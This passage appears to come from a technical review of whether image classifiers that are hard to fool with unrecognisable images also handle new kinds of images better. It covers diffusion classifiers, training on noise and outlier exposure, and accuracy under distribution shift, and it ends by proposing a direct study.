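| Model | Shape bias | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
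| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| ViT-22B (very large discriminative model) | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, trained and tested with diffusion noise | 78% | 43% | 0.18 |

People had an average shape bias of 96%. The generative models came closer to this than any discriminative model, but the last row suggests that much of their shape bias comes from the noise. When Jaini and colleagues added the same kind of noise to an ordinary ResNet-50's images, its shape bias rose from 21% to 78% and its accuracy fell. Noise hides fine texture more than it hides outlines, so a high shape bias is weak evidence that learning to generate images makes a model rely on object structure. The researchers also point out that the models differed in size and training data.

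*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) later extended the results to other kinds of shift, finding that diffusion classifiers consistently did better than discriminative ones when the test images differed from the training set. The proposed reason is that a generative model has to account for the whole image, so it can't rely on one cue. Fetaya and colleagues blamed the same property for models that neglect the class, and whether it helps or hurts may depend on how good the model is. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) also describes diffusion classifiers as resistant to adversarial perturbations.

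Results from related methods give reason for caution about that resistance. Some defences use a diffusion model to clean an image before an ordinary classifier labels it. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes evaluations which found that earlier studies had overestimated the benefit. Robustness fell to 16.8% once the testers controlled the randomness in the cleaning. Another approach trains an ordinary classifier on a diffusion model's internal features. According to *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025), this gives some robustness with little overhead, though less than the best adversarial training. Neither method classifies by p(x|y), so neither tests the 2014 prediction.

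Whether fooling images exist for diffusion classifiers seems to be an open question. Jaini and colleagues tested altered pictures of real objects, and the later results concern shifts and small perturbations. None of this work describes a search for unrecognisable images that these classifiers label confidently.

As Jaini and colleagues set it up, the method can't withhold a label. It picks the class with the smallest error, however large that error is, so even static gets a label. Adding a limit on the error would bring back the problem of images that are easy to reconstruct for the wrong reason. They met a version of this problem with Muse, another image generator, which did no better than chance as a classifier. When Muse could not draw a class convincingly, it left the picture almost unchanged, so that class often had the smallest error.

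The amount of computation required may be one reason for the gap. With the 50,000 queries per class of the 2025 pixel search, a diffusion classifier with 1,000 classes would need at least 50 million reconstructions for each target class, and many more to average over noise levels. A search on ten classes would need far less computation. Running it once on the label probability alone and once with a limit on the reconstruction error would show whether the model labels strange images less confidently on its own, or only after someone adds the check that Nguyen and colleagues had in mind.

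## Are networks that are harder to fool better at handling new kinds of images?

According to step 3 of the inference, confident labels on unrecognisable images are a sign that a network will do badly on new kinds of real images. If that is right, networks that are harder to fool should label sketches, paintings and other new kinds of real images more accurately than equally good networks that are easier to fool. Training that removes the confident labels might also improve accuracy on such images. This second prediction follows less strictly, because training could remove the sign without removing its cause, but it is easier to test.

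### Training a network to be unsure about noise

Hein and colleagues, who proved that ReLU networks become certain far from their training data, also tried to train some of this certainty away. They added a term for noise to the usual loss:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\ln p_{y_i}(x_i) \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\max_k\, \ln p_k(z)\Big]$$

Here p_k is the network's confidence in class k, the x_i are training images with labels y_i, and z is a noise image. The new term is lowest when the network divides its probability equally among the classes. With λ set to 1, each training step used as many noise images as real ones. To make the noise, the researchers drew random pixel values or scrambled the pixels of training images. They then blurred the result and stretched its contrast, which produced soft blotches rather than fine static.

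A second version adds a search for the worst case. For each noise image, gradient ascent first changes every pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, to make the network as confident as possible in any class. The network then trains on the result, so the new term becomes

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\max_{\lVert u - z\rVert_\infty \le 0.3}\; \max_k\, \ln p_k(u)\Big]$$

This is adversarial training applied to noise instead of photographs. For testing, the researchers lengthened the search from 40 steps to 200. The resulting images had no structure resembling the training images, so those that got confident labels were fooling images. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10, in per cent.

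| | Normal training | Trained on noise | Trained on searched noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | 8.87 | 8.87 | 8.44 |
| Average confidence on test photographs | 94.9 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| on noise | 82.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| on searched noise | 100.0 | 98.5 | 11.2 |
| on house numbers | 80.0 | 32.7 | 26.3 |
| on CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4 | 76.1 | 76.4 |
| on photographs of classrooms | 73.8 | 73.5 | 74.5 |

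Training on searched noise brought confidence on such noise close to 10%, the level of an equal split across ten classes, and barely changed test error. On MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-100, the same training reduced confidence on searched noise from 100% to between 1.3% and 16.2%, while test error stayed within 0.3 percentage points of normal training. Training can therefore sharply reduce a network's confidence on this kind of fooling image without noticeably affecting how well it recognises ordinary pictures.

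However, training on searched noise lowered confidence on only some kinds of unfamiliar images. The CIFAR-10 network became less confident on house numbers, perhaps because these pictures are smooth and blurry like the training noise, but it was as confident as before on photographs of unfamiliar objects and rooms. The benefit also varied between datasets. When Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise and clipped it to the valid range, the CIFAR-10 network trained on searched noise was still more than 95% confident on 3.4% of the images, and the SVHN network on 50.2%. They did not test evolved patterns or nearly black images, or measure accuracy under natural shifts.

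### Using real photographs as outliers

Noise may be too easy to recognise as noise. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) report that when they used distorted, noisy images as examples of the unfamiliar, the classifier quickly memorised the pattern and got no better at detecting anything else. They therefore used large collections of real pictures outside the training classes. Their method, outlier exposure, adds a penalty for each such picture x′:

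$$\lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ln p_k(x')\Big]$$

As with the noise term, the penalty is lowest when the network splits its probability equally over the K classes. The researchers fine-tuned trained networks with this penalty for ten passes through the data and tested them on kinds of images that were not among the outliers. The AUROC for telling familiar from unfamiliar images by confidence rose from 89.3% to 97.8% for CIFAR-10 and from 64.9% to 92.2% for Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. For telling CIFAR-10 images from Gaussian noise, it rose from 94.7% to 99.6%, although the outliers used in fine-tuning were real pictures.

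Hendrycks and colleagues chose the weight λ so that its effect on ordinary test accuracy was negligible. Their method therefore changed the network's confidence while barely changing its accuracy, as training on noise had. Later researchers measured accuracy on altered images.

### Less confidence, and often less accuracy

In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned CIFAR-10 networks with outlier exposure, using shrunken ImageNet pictures as outliers. They then tested the networks on photographs with 15 kinds of corruption. The table shows some of the error rates, in per cent.

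| Change to the test photographs | Normal training | After outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Brightness | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| Fog | 9.6 | 11.4 |
| Contrast | 18.2 | 17.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 53.4 | 67.2 |
| Impulse noise | 44.1 | 70.9 |
| Blur as if through frosted glass | 42.4 | 82.0 |
| Average of all 15 | 23.6 | 32.4 |

The networks became better at giving unfamiliar images low confidence but worse at labelling corrupted ones, the opposite of what step 3 suggests. Most of the drop in accuracy came from noise and glass blur. A network fine-tuned on outliers may be treating very noisy photographs as outliers too. In a related test on the noisiest photographs, such a network spread its probability almost evenly over the ten classes. The entropy of its predictions was 2.28, and an equal split would give ln 10, or about 2.30.

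The increase in errors on noisy photographs depends on the training weight, λ. In a test with milder noise, the normal network mislabelled 9.6% of the noisy photographs, and 35.2% of unfamiliar images passed a cut-off that accepted 95% of familiar ones. With λ at 0.0005, a thousandth of the usual weight, 8.4% of unfamiliar images passed and the network mislabelled 13.6% of the noisy photographs. Raising λ to its usual weight reduced the share of unfamiliar images that passed only to 5.6%, but increased the error on noisy photographs to 18.5%.

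The effect also depends on the dataset. With 200 ImageNet classes, outlier exposure slightly lowered the average error on corrupted photographs, from 57.9% to 57.1%. It also improved detection only slightly, raising the AUROC from 87.0% to 89.1%.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied shifts that are closer to natural ones than synthetic corruptions are. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure and tested it on STL-10 and CINIC-10, two other collections of photographs with the same or nearly the same classes. Outlier exposure reduced accuracy on these and on corrupted photographs by more than 10%. Accuracy on ordinary test photographs also fell, so the loss isn't specific to new kinds of images. Ordinary accuracy may have held up in the other studies because they used gentler fine-tuning.

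### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Zhang and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain the loss of accuracy. For K classes, it states that

$$\text{loss on altered images} \;\ge\; C - \sqrt{2}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sqrt{L_{\text{out}} - \ln K}\,\Big] - 2d$$

where L_out is the outlier penalty on unfamiliar images, d measures how differently networks can behave on altered and unfamiliar images, and C does not depend on the particular network. As training pushes L_out down to its minimum of ln K, the lower limit on the loss rises.

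But the theorem limits the loss, not the number of errors. Its proof implies that with ten classes and unambiguous labels, C is at most 0.8. A network that assigns 44% to the correct class on every altered image, and about 6% to each other class, has a loss of 0.82, so it satisfies the inequality and still labels every image correctly. The theorem therefore shows that low confidence on unfamiliar images can force a network to be less confident on altered photographs, but not that the network must mislabel them. The measured errors need another explanation, such as the way fine-tuning changes the features.

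The same researchers' method avoids most of the loss. It trains the network to produce a second measure of uncertainty, which should be high on outliers, while keeping the spread of the class probabilities on outliers unchanged. The average error on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs was 23.7%, almost the same as under normal training. Only 5.9% of unfamiliar images passed the 95% cut-off, compared with 42.0% when using the original network's softmax confidence. This network can detect unfamiliar images well, but its softmax probabilities on them should be about as confident as before. Training can therefore change three abilities separately: detecting that an image is unfamiliar, giving it a low softmax confidence, and labelling altered images correctly.

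Low confidence on an altered image is not always a fault. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that some changes, such as artefacts in medical images, can make an image unsuitable for the task, so that the best response is to reject it even if it still shows a familiar class. A test that counts only correct labels gives a network no credit for rejecting such an image. Networks also tend to be less sure under natural shifts. Kang and colleagues found that predictions on sketches and artistic renditions drifted towards a constant guess. Mistakes on these images are therefore often less confident than the near-certain labels that networks give to fooling images.

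### Ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy on many shifts

Comparing networks requires care, because better networks tend to be better at many things at once. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained or collected more than 3,000 models and compared each model's accuracy on ordinary test images with its accuracy on shifted ones. For many shifts, the results lay close to a straight line:

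$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{ordinary accuracy}) + b$$

The function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 90% to 95% is about three times as large as one from 50% to 55%. The line explained 99.6% of the variation for 219 ImageNet models tested on new photographs gathered to replicate the ImageNet test set. For CIFAR-10 models, it explained 99.5% on STL-10 and 99.1% on CINIC-10. For satellite pictures from later years, it explained 98.4%.

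On shifts like these, ordinary accuracy already predicts a network's performance so well that knowing how hard the network is to fool can add very little. The same line also fitted logistic regression, nearest neighbours and kernel machines, which follow quite different rules far from their training images. Miller and colleagues did not measure confidence, but these differences evidently did not move the models far from the line.

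Step 3 could still be right about other shifts. The line fitted poorly for Gaussian noise, one of the corruptions on which outlier exposure did most harm. It fitted well for fog and fairly well for brightness, where outlier exposure had little effect. The largest exception was finding tumours in tissue samples. Among models with about 95% accuracy on samples from familiar hospitals, accuracy on samples from a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. These models must differ in something other than ordinary accuracy, and nobody has checked whether it also affects how easy they are to fool.

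*Accuracy on the wrong line*, by Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), identifies conditions that reverse the relationship, so that models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse under a shift. Noisy training data combined with features irrelevant to the task can be enough to cause this. The paper proves a lower limit on the error of linear classifiers under the shift.

Nuisance features could also link fooling to natural shifts. Suppose a linear classifier separates cats from dogs with the score

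$$z = 2u + 0.1\sum_{i=1}^{400} n_i$$

where u is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the n_i are nuisance features that vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2. On ordinary photographs the nuisance part typically adds or subtracts only 0.4, so the classifier is almost always right. A search that sets every n_i to 0.5 adds 20 to the score, and an image with no cat in it (u = 0) is labelled "cat" with practically 100% confidence. A new camera that raises every n_i by 0.1 adds 4, enough to turn a typical dog's score from −2 to 2. The same weights cause both failures, and removing them would cure both.

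The link holds only for shifts that move the nuisance features in a common direction. A sketch that weakens u without changing the nuisance features would cause mistakes for a different reason, and how easily the classifier is fooled would not predict them. Training on one kind of noise might also teach a deep network to recognise that noise without removing the weights responsible. The confident labels would then disappear, but the weakness would remain. The results on training for low confidence therefore don't rule out a common cause.

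### Three networks and fifty-four

Gupta and colleagues searched for fooling images for AlexNet, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, but they did not test the networks on corrupted photographs, renditions or sketches. ViT-B/16 is the most accurate of the three on ordinary photographs and AlexNet the least. If the networks follow the usual trend, ViT-B/16 should also do best on shifted images. Yet pixel searches fooled ViT-B/16 most easily, the reverse of what step 3 predicts. CPPN searches, however, fooled AlexNet most easily.

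Three networks are too few to establish whether networks that are harder to fool handle new kinds of images better, even if the order were always the same. Three networks can be ranked in only six ways, so two unrelated rankings would match completely one time in six.

In a much larger comparison, Li and colleagues tested 54 ImageNet models with nine kinds of architecture. They plotted each model's accuracy on ordinary photographs against how well its softmax confidence separated those photographs from unfamiliar ones, measured by AUROC. More accurate models generally separated them better, and the relationship was nearly linear for models of low to medium accuracy. Above about 75% accuracy, results varied more on one of the two collections of unfamiliar photographs, and a model's pretraining data mattered more.

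Accuracy on many kinds of shifted images also rises with ordinary accuracy, so networks that give unfamiliar images relatively low confidence will tend to do better on shifted ones, even if neither ability helps the other. A simple correlation between the two abilities would therefore be weak support for step 3.

The unfamiliar images in this comparison were also not selected to fool the networks, and a network can behave differently on images found by a search. With a cut-off that accepted 95% of ordinary photographs, 66.2% of texture pictures passed for ResNet-50 and 58.6% for ViT-B/16. By this measure, the transformer, ViT-B/16, was better at rejecting unfamiliar images, although pixel searches fool it more easily than ResNet-50. The two studies may not have used the same trained versions of the networks.

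### Does adversarial training help?

Salvatore and colleagues found in their searches that adversarially trained networks tend to be harder to fool. If step 3 were right, these networks should also do well on natural shifts.

The available comparison gives little support for the idea that networks that are harder to fool handle new kinds of images better. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models and found that robustness to synthetic changes, including adversarial perturbations, often brought little or no robustness to natural shifts. The main exception to the lack of progress on natural shifts was training on larger and more varied collections of images. Such training exposes a network to more kinds of pictures, which is a more direct way to improve its accuracy on new ones than removing its confidence on noise. But they did not measure how easily fooling images deceived the models,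 so their result tests step 3 only if we assume that robust models also resist those images.

### A direct test

A better study than any described here would take many networks, search for fooling images for each with the same method and the same number of queries, and measure accuracy on several natural shifts. The researchers would then fit a line that predicts shifted accuracy from ordinary accuracy and check whether networks that are harder to fool lie above it.

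Adversarially trained networks are less confident even on ordinary photographs, so the search for a fooling image should stop when the network's confidence reaches its typical level on photographs it labels correctly, rather than at a fixed threshold. The network's score would be the number of queries the search took. Running the search with both pixel changes and CPPN patterns would show whether the result depends on the search method.

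The study would need about 85 networks to have an 80% chance of detecting a modest correlation of 0.3, and more if many were closely related. Testing that many is feasible. The pixel search by Gupta and colleagues took 0.58 hours for all 1,000 classes on ResNet-50 and 1.65 hours on ViT-B/16, so 85 networks of similar size would take roughly 50 to 140 hours. The study should include some shifts where ordinary accuracy is a poor predictor of accuracy on the new images, as with the tissue samples, because on other shifts ordinary accuracy leaves little variation to explain.

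A second experiment could test cause and effect by repeating Hein and colleagues' training on searched noise with ImageNet photographs, using a different value of λ for each copy of one network. If the copies became steadily harder to fool while their accuracy on sketches stayed the same, resistance to fooling would not be what makes a network handle new kinds of images well. If accuracy rose on sketches but did not change on ordinary photographs, step 3 would have its first direct support.
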